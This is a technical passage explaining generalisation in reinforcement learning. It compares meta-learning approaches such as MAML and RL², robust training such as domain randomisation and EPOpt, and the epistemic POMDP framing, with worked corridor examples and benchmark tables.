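At $w=3$ the gradient is so small that a single step hardly changes the policy. MAML therefore selects $w=0$ as the starting point, where the policy is undecided and evidence in either direction changes it a lot.

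The original paper shows the same idea with supervised learning. A network trained with MAML on many sine waves could fit a new wave from a handful of points, even if they all lay in one half of the range, whereas a network trained on all the waves without MAML could not.

In reinforcement learning, MAML can't change its policy until it has finished at least one episode, and its starting policy may do badly in that episode, as random pressing does in the corridor.

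#### Remembering what happened

RL² puts the learning rule inside a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current observation, its previous action and reward, and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The memory persists across episodes within a trial and resets when a new task begins. The network's weights stay fixed while it adapts, so in the corridor a single surprising move is enough to change its next action.

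An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights to maximise the total reward over the trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exploration in RL² as implicit, because an agent that explores quickly has more episodes left to use what it finds.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) compared RL² with human-designed algorithms for two well-studied problems. In the first, a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The second used randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. The table gives average total rewards.

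| Problem | Episodes in a trial | Random choice | RL² | Best designed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 machines | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bandit, 50 machines | 500 | 249.6 | 438.9 | 463.7 |
| Random MDPs | 10 | 100.1 | 156.2 | 150.2 |
| Random MDPs | 100 | 999.4 | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 |

RL² did well in short trials but fell behind in long ones. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to copy the Gittins index, the best hand-designed algorithm on the hardest bandit problem, and it performed as well as the index. The network was therefore capable of a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, so the shortfall came from the training.

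RL² and MAML also differ in how they adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Beck and colleagues explain that RL² approximates the best possible policy for the family of tasks it was trained on, but may adapt badly to tasks outside it. Under certain conditions, MAML can keep improving on any task because its inner loop is a general learning algorithm.

#### Inferring the context

A further approach is to estimate the context explicitly and give the estimate to the policy. The agent then faces the easier problem of acting in a task that it already knows. An encoder $g$ turns the last $k$ transitions into a short code $z_t$, and a model $d$ uses the code to predict how the state will change. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, training reduces the prediction error

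$$\big\| d(s_t, a_t, z_t) - (s_{t+1} - s_t) \big\|^2$$

In the corridor, if the agent presses "right" and its position falls by 1, that one transition is enough to show that the buttons are reversed. The encoder learns this without reward, since the same press has a different effect in each world. But a model that predicts only movement can't distinguish tasks that differ only in reward, such as two corridors with goals at opposite ends.

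### Training one policy for the hard cases

The main alternative to adapting is to train a single policy on many environments. Domain randomisation draws a new context for each training episode and maximises the average return. EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, concentrates on the environments where the policy does worst:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\,R_\theta(\pi)\;\big|\;R_\theta(\pi)\le y\,\big], \qquad P_\theta\big(R_\theta(\pi)\le y\big)=\varepsilon$$

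With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, only the worst tenth of environments count. The two objectives can select different policies. In the corridor, the deterministic policy averages 11.5 steps and random pressing about 14, but in the deterministic policy's worse world it takes 20 steps and random pressing takes about 14. Domain randomisation would therefore select the deterministic policy, and EPOpt with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would select random pressing. Both policies take far more steps than the adaptive policy, which takes 4.

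In practice EPOpt runs a batch of episodes, each in a newly drawn environment, and trains on the episodes with the lowest returns. An unlucky episode in an easy environment can therefore count as a hard case.

### The 2018 comparison

Neither adaptation nor EPOpt came out ahead in an influential early test. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared both with plain algorithms on six control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. The agents received the state directly, without images, and only the dynamics varied.

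Each task had three versions. The deterministic version kept every parameter at its default value, and the random version drew each parameter from an interval around the default. The extreme version drew each one from ranges on either side of that interval. For a one-legged hopping robot, for example, friction was 0.8 in the deterministic version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

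Packer and colleagues measured how often an agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, and reduced the results to three measures:

- **Default:** success after training and testing on the deterministic version.
- **Interpolation:** success after training and testing on the random version.
- **Extrapolation:** the geometric mean of success in three harder tests. Agents trained on the deterministic version faced the random and extreme versions, and agents trained on the random version faced the extreme one.

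They built both EPOpt and RL² on two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO. The table gives average success rates in per cent. Recurrent networks have memory, unlike feed-forward ones.

| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
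| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Recurrent | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Recurrent | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. This clearly holds for RL², which did worse than plain A2C even though it was scored on the second episode of each trial, after a practice episode. It also holds for three of the four combinations of EPOpt with a base algorithm and network. The fourth, EPOpt with PPO and a feed-forward network, beat plain PPO on all three measures and had the highest interpolation score of all. Its advantage came from the three tasks with continuous actions, and it did worse than PPO on the others.

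These results are weak evidence against adaptation in general. Feed-forward A2C lost only 1.5 points between the default and interpolation measures, so not knowing the parameters seems to have hurt it little. RL² also trained poorly, often failing to solve even the deterministic version. With PPO, part of the problem was the recurrent network, which did badly even without RL², but with A2C the recurrent network worked well until Packer and colleagues added RL².

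RL² did succeed on one task. With A2C it kept a pendulum upright in 99.8% of interpolation tests and scored 81.8% on extrapolation.

### Learning rules can overfit too

A meta-learner can do well in its training tasks and still adapt poorly to new ones. Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two Procgen games with image observations. In their version of CoinRun, the coin could be at the far left or far right of the level, outside the agent's view. In Heist, the agent had to collect keys, open doors and find a gem. Each trial gave the agent two episodes in the same level.

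After training on 100,000 levels, an RL² agent behaved as intended in new levels. It searched for the coin or gem in the first episode and went straight to it in the second. With fewer levels it overfitted, and it needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test scores. The gap was large with Procgen's recommended training sets of 200 or 500 levels. It was smaller in Heist, but only because the agent also did badly in training.

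The difficulty of the training levels also mattered. Training on easy levels could be enough for an agent to cope with new levels of mixed difficulty in Heist, but not in the modified CoinRun. Alver and Precup attribute the difference to the risk of exploring in CoinRun, where a wrong move can kill the agent before it has learned anything useful for the second episode.

RL² was also the only meta-learner that trained successfully in the study. Of the others tried, one performed very poorly, one needed too much computer memory and one ran too slowly. The study left out MAML because earlier work had found it too computationally demanding for tasks of this kind. The study covers only two games, with three runs for each result, but it shows that an agent with a procedure for adapting still needs varied training.

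### Evidence from changed dynamics since 2025

#### When no single policy can work

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* introduced the Actuator Inversion Benchmark in 2026, which separates the two situations that the 2018 comparison mixed together. In the benchmark's overlapping families, which vary quantities such as gravity, friction and motor strength, one policy without memory or context can do well in every environment. In the non-overlapping families, every such policy does badly in at least one environment, for example because some environments reverse the motors or swap two controls.

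Agents trained on 20 contexts in each family. The tests were zero-shot, so any adaptation had to happen within the scored episode. The table gives average scores over training and new contexts, scaled so that each environment's lower bound is 0 and its upper bound is 1.

| Method | What it knows about the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Nothing | 0.71 | 0.41 |
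| Amago | Whatever its recurrent memory retains | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Concat | The true values, as extra inputs | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | The true values, which alter its weights | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA | An estimate, as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA*-SH | An estimate, which alters its weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

In the overlapping families, giving the agent the true context as an extra input did not improve on domain randomisation, and the best method gained only 0.05. In the non-overlapping families, DMA*-SH scored almost twice as much as domain randomisation, and every method with some access to the context gained at least 0.31. In the real tasks, as in the corridor, the benefit depended on whether different contexts required incompatible actions.

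DMA*-SH outscored both methods that received the true context values, even though these should be at least as useful as an estimate. The way an agent uses the context evidently matters as well. If $c = 1$ stands for normal buttons and $c = -1$ for reversed ones, and $d = \pm 1$ is the direction the agent wants to go, then the correct button is $c \times d$. No weighted sum of $c$ and $d$ has the right sign in all four cases. A network that receives $c$ as an extra input can learn the product in its hidden layers. DMA*-SH makes this easier with a hypernetwork, a second network that uses the estimated context to generate some of the policy's weights.

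Amago's results suggest that recurrent meta-learners have become much more practical since 2018. Amago scored 0.73 in both kinds of family, although it used a considerably larger network than the other methods.

#### Inferring physics inside a world model

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) added a context encoder to DreamerV3 in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment, called a world model, and trains its policy on episodes generated by that model. The researchers tested their method, DALI, on swinging a ball into a cup under varying gravity and string length, and on making a simulated robot walk under varying gravity and motor strength.

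Inside the training range, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, so the encoder had little room to help. The table gives scores outside the training range. The last column shows the better of two agents that received the true context, using a design from *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024). The scores for DreamerV3 alone are calculated from the percentage gains that Röder and colleagues report.

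| Task and input | DreamerV3 alone | With DALI | With the true context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, state features | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Ball in cup, images | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Walking, state features | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

DALI improved on DreamerV3 by 87.9% and 96.4% in the ball task, but by only 4.0% in the walking task. The ball-task percentages are large partly because DreamerV3 scored very low, and the task remained mostly unsolved. The tests included gravity of 0.98 and 19.6 m/s², far outside the training range of 4.9 to 14.7. An encoder trained within that range has to extrapolate in such tests, as a policy does.

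DreamerV3 also has a recurrent memory, so the comparison shows the benefit of a dedicated encoder over a general memory, not the benefit of adapting over a policy that can't adapt. Röder and colleagues argue that a general memory must hold the context, the current state and noise in limited space. They estimate that about 64 steps of a typical 1,000-step episode contain nearly all the information about the context, provided that the agent explores and that distant observations are almost independent. Identifying the task should then take up little of the episode.

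DALI's estimate of the context wasn't always more useful than the true context. In the walking task with images, an agent given the true context scored 0.78, while DALI scored 0.76.

#### Calculating the effect of a new context

If the agent can read the context and its designer knows the physics, it may not need to explore at all. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use the experience collected in one context $\theta_0$ to calculate what would have happened in a nearby context $\theta$:

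$$s'_\theta \approx s'_{\theta_0} + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial \theta}\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

For example, the sliding box slows from 2 to 1.804 m/s in 0.1 seconds when the friction coefficient is 0.2. The derivative of its next speed with respect to the coefficient is $-g\,\Delta t = -0.98$. For a coefficient of 0.4, the formula gives $1.804 - 0.98 \times 0.2 = 1.608$ m/s, which is exact because the next speed is linear in the coefficient. The method corrects the rewards in a similar way and adds the calculated transitions to the training data.

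In more complex environments, the formula is an approximation. Chapman and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated return is at most proportional to $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, the squared distance from the training context. In a grid-world experiment, the error also grew quadratically.

They compared the method with ordinary training in one context and with local domain randomisation, which collects real experience in nearby contexts. On most simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as local domain randomisation without visiting the other contexts. It did better on a pendulum task when the target torque was high, and worse for some directions in a task with a four-legged robot. Ordinary training did best when a running robot's target speed was far from the training value.

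The agent doesn't have to work out which task it faces here, but only because it can observe the context. The practical version also needs deterministic transitions and known derivatives. The proof assumes that the policy changes smoothly with the context, so it doesn't cover the corridor, where the correct button changes suddenly as the context varies.

#### Recognising that nothing has changed

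Some apparent failures to adapt may begin before adaptation starts. Mesbah and Wu distinguish three situations in their October 2026 study of world models that keep learning over time. If the rules are the same, the agent should reuse what it knows. If only some of them still apply, it should adapt. If they are entirely new, it must learn them while keeping its old knowledge.

Their experiments covered only reuse, which should be the easiest case. Predictions from absolute coordinates became less accurate when a room moved, even though its rules stayed the same. Observations that combined coordinates with distances to obstacles gave intermediate results. TD-MPC, one of the two algorithms, learns its own internal code, but this didn't solve the problem. A simple classifier that identified the agent's direction from the code in the training room did not always work in another room.

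Mesbah and Wu suggest that an agent could use its prediction errors to detect when its environment has changed. But their results indicate that such an agent might mistake an unfamiliar position for a new set of rules. In the corridor, an agent that starts 40 cells further along might mispredict the result of its first move and wrongly conclude that someone had reversed the buttons. Mesbah and Wu did not test adaptation, so how often this would happen is unknown.

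### When adapting beats one robust policy

Adapting is worthwhile when different contexts require incompatible actions and the agent can identify its context in a few safe steps. The non-overlapping families in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark meet both conditions, and adapting had a large advantage there. When one policy can do well in every context, domain randomisation is simpler and nearly as good. EPOpt may help if failures in the worst environments matter most.

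The benefit of adapting also depends on how often the context changes. If a fraction $q$ of corridors have reversed buttons, a policy that always presses "right" needs $3 + 17q$ steps on average, while one that tests the button needs $3 + 2q$. With $q = 0.5$ the difference is 7.5 steps, but with $q = 0.01$ it is only 0.15, which may not justify the extra training. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a good use: a robot cook that must learn the layout of every new owner's kitchen. Its developers meta-train it once, and every owner benefits from the faster adaptation.

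Adapting can lose its advantage when exploration is dangerous. Suppose there is a pit one cell to the left of the agent's starting position, and falling in ends the episode with a score of 20. The test press now leads to a score of 3 or 20, so the adaptive policy averages 11.5 in its first episode, no better than a policy without memory. If the agent remembers the fall, it needs only 3 steps in each later episode, and its average over two episodes is 7.25. To do better in a single episode, it would need some way to recognise the reversed buttons before pressing one.

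## Can either problem be rewritten as the other?

Either problem can be rewritten as the other, though neither rewriting makes the problem easier to learn. If the context counts as part of the latent state, a family of tasks with different dynamics becomes one environment with fixed dynamics. Conversely, an agent trained in only some environments can't be sure how the rest work, so even a small latent change can mean it has to identify the task.

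### Adding the context to the state

Irpan and Song call the first rewriting state augmentation. The new state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and a single rule gives the next state in every environment:

$$\tilde T\big((s', \theta) \mid (s, \theta), a\big) = T_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

In the corridor with reversed buttons, for example, let $\theta$ be 1 or −1 and let the two buttons be $a = \pm 1$. The agent's position then changes by $\theta a$ in both kinds of corridor.

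One policy can now be optimal in every environment if it receives $\theta$, as the policies of Chapman and colleagues do. Irpan and Song consider this idea useful but impractical.

The agent can instead infer $\theta$ from its own history, through an explicit estimate or a recurrent memory. Irpan and Song cite a 2018 experiment in which Peng and colleagues varied a simulator's physics while training a recurrent policy and found that the policy's internal state encoded $\theta$.

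History often reveals the context only gradually. Suppose half of all rooms have a slippery floor, where each move has a 20% chance of covering a second cell. A single slip settles the question. After $n$ moves without a slip, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the floor is slippery as

$$\frac{0.8^n}{1 + 0.8^n}$$

This probability falls from 50% at the start to 25% after five moves and 10% after ten. The agent's belief assigns such a probability to each possible context. *MATE* (2026) relies on an older result that the best policy needs only the current state and the belief, however long the history. The current state and the belief together form the state of another MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its rules are the same in every environment, and the agent can in principle calculate its state.

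However, letting the agent use its history doesn't fully restore unchanged optimality. In the reversed corridor, testing a button still adds two steps. An agent that tests has the best average performance of any agent that starts without knowing which corridor it is in, but it isn't optimal in each corridor separately. Its shortfall shrinks if ordinary actions reveal the context, as when the friction can be worked out from a sliding box's first two speeds.

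The agent may not need to identify the context completely. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) distinguishes the information needed to identify a context from the information needed to act almost optimally without identifying it. If the shortest route across a floor is best whatever the chance of slipping, the agent needs no information about that chance to choose its route. In medicine, the agent can need considerable information to act almost optimally. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) treats the differences between patients as a hidden context, so the best next treatment generally depends on all earlier treatments and measurements.

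*RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) proves that when the context is hidden, the number of episodes an agent needs to learn can grow exponentially with the number of contexts. Efficient learning becomes possible if someone reveals the true context after each episode. A designer with a simulator can do this, and can also train a teacher that sees the context and a student that doesn't. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) uses this arrangement because an agent that learns only from rare rewards often needs an impractical amount of experience to learn how to gather information. However, a teacher that knows the context has no reason to explore, so a student that only copied its actions might never learn to explore.

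### What limited training leaves unknown

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) do the opposite rewriting in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read all the training zoos' maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only, say, 90% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek. The map contains all the necessary information, and the robot's uncertainty comes entirely from its limited training.

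The same uncertainty arises in the key-and-exit room if every wall was red during training. The agent can't tell whether it is in family A, where colour never matters, or family B, where the exit gives the reward without the key if the wall is green. Suppose it starts in a green room, with the exit one cell to its right and the key four cells to its left. The table gives the number of steps to the reward.

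| Plan | Family A | Family B | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key first | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Try the exit, then fetch the key if necessary | 11 | 1 | 6 |

Trying the exit first is better on average if the probability of family B is above 20%. This plan requires memory. If the exit gives no reward, the agent steps back into its starting cell, still without the key, and the image looks the same as it did at the start. A deterministic policy without memory would keep returning to the exit for the rest of the episode.

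Only one latent variable has changed here, and the image shows its new value. The room is still a block MDP. Even so, the best plan is to run a test and adapt to the result, as an agent would under the task-distribution framing.

Ghosh and colleagues call the general version the epistemic POMDP. (A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge.) Let $D$ be the training data and $P(M \mid D)$ the probability, given those data, that $M$ is the true environment or family of environments. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of $M$ from this distribution. The agent then acts in $M$ without knowing which one it is. A policy's return in this imaginary problem is

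$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

and it equals the policy's expected return at test time, as long as the prior probabilities behind $P$ are right. The agent can ignore its uncertainty if a single policy is optimal in every $M$ that the data allow. Unchanged optimality within the true family isn't enough, because the agent doesn't know which family is the true one. Families A and B each have an optimal policy, but the two policies disagree about green rooms.

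*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) classes the epistemic POMDP as a Bayes-adaptive MDP in which the objective is the agent's performance at test time. Both rewritings therefore lead to the same kind of problem, in which the agent must act well given a belief about which environment it is in.

### Guessing a label until it is right

Ghosh and colleagues use a guessing game to show how much the best test policy can differ from the best training policy. An agent sees a picture and guesses its label, receiving a reward of −1 for each wrong guess, until a correct guess ends the episode. Each training picture has one correct label, so the best policy in training names it on the first guess.

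Suppose a new picture leaves the agent with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three labels. If it eliminates wrong labels, starting with the most likely, it needs an average of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.7 \text{ guesses}$$

An agent without a memory can't eliminate anything, so it must use the same probabilities for every guess. If it picks label $y$ with probability $q_y$, it needs an average of $1/q_y$ guesses when $y$ is correct, and $\sum_y p_y / q_y$ overall. This sum is smallest when $q_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$, which gives

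$$\big(\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.3} + \sqrt{0.2}\big)^2 \approx 2.9 \text{ guesses}$$

The best such policy picks the three labels 42%, 32% and 26% of the time, which is closer to even than the agent's beliefs. An agent that always repeats the likeliest label is right on its first guess half the time and never right otherwise, so with a limit of 20 guesses it averages 10.5 guesses.

Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained DQN on 10,000 of the pictures. On new pictures, the agent kept repeating its wrong guesses. Poor exploration in training could not explain this, because the training data included every possible guess for each picture. A version that guessed at random after a first mistake did better than plain DQN, as did an agent that worked by elimination. All three did equally well in training, so the training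 scores gave no reason to prefer an agent that could recover from a mistake.

A policy that is optimal in nearly every environment consistent with the data can still be a poor choice. In an example from the appendix of *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or switch places. If switching earns a reward of 1 in 99% of the possible environments and −199 in the other 1%, always switching is optimal in 99% of them, but its average reward per step is $0.99 - 1.99 = -1$. Choosing at random between switching and staying averages −0.5, and always staying averages 0.

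The best policy without memory may even take an action that isn't optimal in any environment. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one environment and −2 in another, action 2 does the reverse, and both environments are equally likely. An agent that knew its environment would never stay put for a reward of 0, but an agent without memory can do no better. An agent with memory can try action 1 once, for an average reward of −0.5, and then earn 1 on every later step, which gives an average total of 8.5 over ten steps.

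Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the goal is at either the far left or the far right of a tree of left and right turns, ten levels deep. A sensible policy without memory picks a side at random and then keeps turning the same way, so it succeeds on half its attempts. A policy that picks every turn at random succeeds on one attempt in 1,024.

### An early algorithm

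Exact probabilities for every possible environment are out of reach in a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It works as follows:

1. Draw four samples from the 200 training levels, each with 200 draws and with repeats allowed. An average sample then contains about 127 different levels.
2. Train one policy on each sample with PPO, and penalise it for differing from the combined policy.
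3. Form the combined policy by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescaling these numbers to add up to 1.

Suppose one policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and another goes left 20% of the time and right 80%. The combined policy goes left 53% of the time and right 47%. An action remains likely if even one policy favours it, which is appropriate when the policies disagree because the data don't determine which action is better.

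LEEP achieved higher test returns than PPO in three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball), matched it in BigFish, and had a smaller generalisation gap in all four. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, and LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

These 2021 results test only half of the theory, because LEEP's policies have no memory. The algorithm can hedge between possible environments but can't rule any out. Four samples are also a crude approximation of the full range of environments consistent with the data, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge.

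Later work has applied the theory to language models. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each candidate answer to a mathematics problem as a possible environment. If four answers are equally likely, a policy that can't respond to feedback finds the right one a quarter of the time, while a policy that tries them in turn always finds it. The paper's training method used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO, a standard algorithm. The model gets no reward at test time, though, so it has to judge its own attempts.

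### Small differences can be hard to learn

The latent-change framing draws some of its appeal from the intuition that similar environments make an easy problem. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, tested this intuition mathematically. They considered environments with the same states and actions, episodes of $H$ steps, and a total reward of at most 1. Let $\xi_r$ be the largest difference between two environments' rewards for the same action in the same state, and $\xi_{tr}$ the largest difference between their probabilities for the next state. An older result, the Simulation Lemma, says that a policy's returns in two such environments differ by at most

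$$H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

If $H = 100$ and only the rewards differ, by at most 0.0001 per step, the bound is 0.01, so a policy trained in one environment will do almost as well in any other. If the rewards differ by up to 0.01 per step, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing. The intuition is therefore correct for differences much smaller than $1/H$.

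For larger differences, Malik and colleagues defined two conditions. Both limit $\xi_r$ and $\xi_{tr}$, and both require one policy to be nearly optimal in every environment. They differ in where that policy must do well:

- **Weak Proximity:** it must be nearly optimal from the starting state.
- **Strong Proximity:** it must be nearly optimal from every state, including states that it would never reach by itself.

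Under Weak Proximity, learning can take a number of queries that grows like the smaller of $|A|^H$ and $2^d$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the number of steps, and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. With 4 actions, 20 steps and at least 40 features, that is about a trillion queries. This holds even if the environments have identical, deterministic dynamics, their rewards differ by only about $1/H$, and the agent can query a simulator from any state. It also holds if each environment is easy to solve alone and the shared policy is optimal in all of them.

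In a version of Malik and colleagues' robot example, each task has several goals, and reaching any of them completes the task, but only one goal is common to all the tasks. A robot can easily find a goal in each task without learning which one is shared. In the mathematical construction, the shared route is one of $|A|^H$ possible routes, and small differences in reward are enough to hide it.

The environments in this proof satisfy unchanged optimality, since a single policy is optimal from the start in all of them. A good policy therefore exists, but the agent may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Adaptation doesn't avoid this difficulty. Malik and colleagues prove that an agent may need exponentially many training queries before it can solve a new environment substantially faster than it could without training.

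Strong Proximity makes learning efficient when the environments share dynamics without chance. The algorithm builds a sequence of actions one step at a time. At each step it samples $n$ environments, replays the actions chosen so far, tries every possible next action, and estimates how much reward is still available afterwards. It then keeps the action with the best average. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return with probability $1-\delta$, when the shared policy and the estimates are exact, it needs

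$$n = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

With 4 actions, 20 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $n$ is about 323,000. The algorithm tries about 26 million actions in total, compared with a trillion queries under the weaker condition.

The rewards may differ by any amount here, because $\xi_r$ doesn't appear in the guarantee. The size of a change therefore matters less than whether the same actions remain good everywhere. Repainting the wall meets this condition if the agent already has a decoder that ignores colour. Malik and colleagues suggest that their algorithm might apply if such a decoder is available in advance, but warn that learning one can be as inefficient as solving the original problem.

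Both results have limited practical relevance. The first concerns the worst case, and ordinary families of tasks may be much easier. The second covers what Malik and colleagues call a toy setting, and they expect the true dividing line to lie between the two conditions.

### Adapting only to what has changed

AdaRL combines the two framings by treating some changes as irrelevant and adapting to the others. In Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, the context has separate parts for changes in the observation function, the dynamics and the reward. For the room, these could be a dimmer renderer, a slippery floor and a rule that the exit works without the key. AdaRL proceeds in four steps:

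1. It collects data in several training environments with a random policy.
2. It fits a model of all the environments at once. The model includes a record of which variables affect which others, and only the context may differ between environments.
3. It keeps the latent variables and parts of the context that affect the reward, now or later, and trains one policy $\pi(s^{\min}, \theta^{\min})$ on them.
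4. In a new environment, it uses a few samples to estimate the context and applies the same policy without further training.

The renderer's settings are never part of $\theta^{\min}$. Knowing them helps the agent decode an image, but the best action in each latent state doesn't depend on them. The slippery floor belongs in $\theta^{\min}$ if it can affect later rewards.

Huang and colleagues tested AdaRL on CartPole with new values of gravity and cart mass. They compared it with CAVIA and PEARL, two meta-learning methods that also adapt a small set of numbers but don't divide the changes into separate parts. Each method got 50 samples from the new environment. The table gives average scores for agents that received the true state instead of images. "Pooled training" is one fixed policy trained on all the source environments, and the last column shows an agent trained entirely in the new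 environment.

| Change | Pooled training | CAVIA | PEARL | AdaRL | Trained in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, inside the training range | 1,099 | 1,603 | 1,647 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity, outside | 205 | 392 | 435 | 508 | 694 |
| Mass, inside | 749 | 2,140 | 1,784 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Mass, outside | 371 | 973 | 794 | 1,002 | 1,406 |
| Both, inside | 365 | 1,013 | 1,261 | 1,428 | 1,984 |
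| Both, outside | 337 | 648 | 544 | 689 | 939 |

AdaRL scored highest of the transfer methods in every row, but some of its leads were small and the scores varied widely over 30 runs. A version without the record of which variables affect which did worse in all six rows, so that record seems to help.

AdaRL needs little data to adapt because it used a lot in training, with 10,000 trials of 40 steps from each source environment. Its guarantee that the correct structure can be identified from the data assumes that the agent observes the latent state, so it doesn't cover image observations. Random actions also may not produce useful data in every environment. In the room, a random policy would rarely carry the key to the exit, so its data might contain little information about a change in the reward.

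### What the rewritings leave out

Both rewritings preserve the expected return of every policy, but the notation $(s, \theta)$ can hide the fact that an agent may have to give up reward to learn $\theta$, because it makes $\theta$ look like any other part of the state. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with two slot machines. The training data cover only the first machine, which pays 1 half the time, so a cautious agent always plays that one. Suppose the second machine pays 1 either every time or never. If it never pays, trying it once loses an average of 0.5. If it always pays, the agent gains about 50 over 100 plays by switching to it.

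Ni and colleagues applied the same principle to larger problems with NEUBAY, an agent that trains on a fixed set of past data. It learns many possible models of the environment and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. On 33 datasets it was competitive with the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. Its advantage was clearest when the data came from poor behaviour, because such data contains few good actions to copy.

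They also point out a difference that the shared mathematics hides. In meta-reinforcement learning, the tasks really do vary. However long an agent trains in corridors, it can't know which buttons the next one will have. In the epistemic POMDP, there is one true environment, and the uncertainty comes from limited data. Training in a few green rooms would show whether family A or family B is true, and the agent would never need to test the exit again.

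If training includes no green rooms, the choice between the two plans depends on the probability the agent assigns to family B. The designer has to supply this probability because the red rooms fit both families. If it is wrong, the policy that is best in the epistemic POMDP may not be best in the real room.

The best plan also depends on how many episodes count. With one episode, trying the exit first is worthwhile only if family B has a probability above 20%. If the agent plays the same green room ten times and remembers what it learns, fetching the key first takes 90 steps in total. Trying the exit in the first episode takes 92 steps in family A and 10 in family B, so the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

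## How should a failure after a small latent change be measured and interpreted?

A drop in an agent's raw score after a small latent change doesn't show whether the agent failed, or how. The new situation may simply offer less reward. If the agent did fail, it may have lost its skill or used that skill to reach the wrong goal.

### What counts as a small change?

Suppose the room has a short wall in the middle and the key lies two steps from the agent. Moving the key by one cell can put it on the far side of the wall, which lengthens the shortest path to it from 2 steps to 12. The change could be measured as one cell, two image tiles or ten extra steps, but none of these is its true size, because latent variables have no natural scale. Changes in different variables also can't be converted to a common scale, so nobody can say whether turning a camera by 10° is a bigger change than moving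 a bowl by 10 cm.

The most useful measure is probably how the change affects good behaviour. This means calculating how far the optimal return falls and how much the old behaviour would earn in the new situation. If the exit is five steps from the key in both cases and $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal return falls only from 0.94 to 0.85, but an agent that keeps walking to the key's old cell earns nothing.

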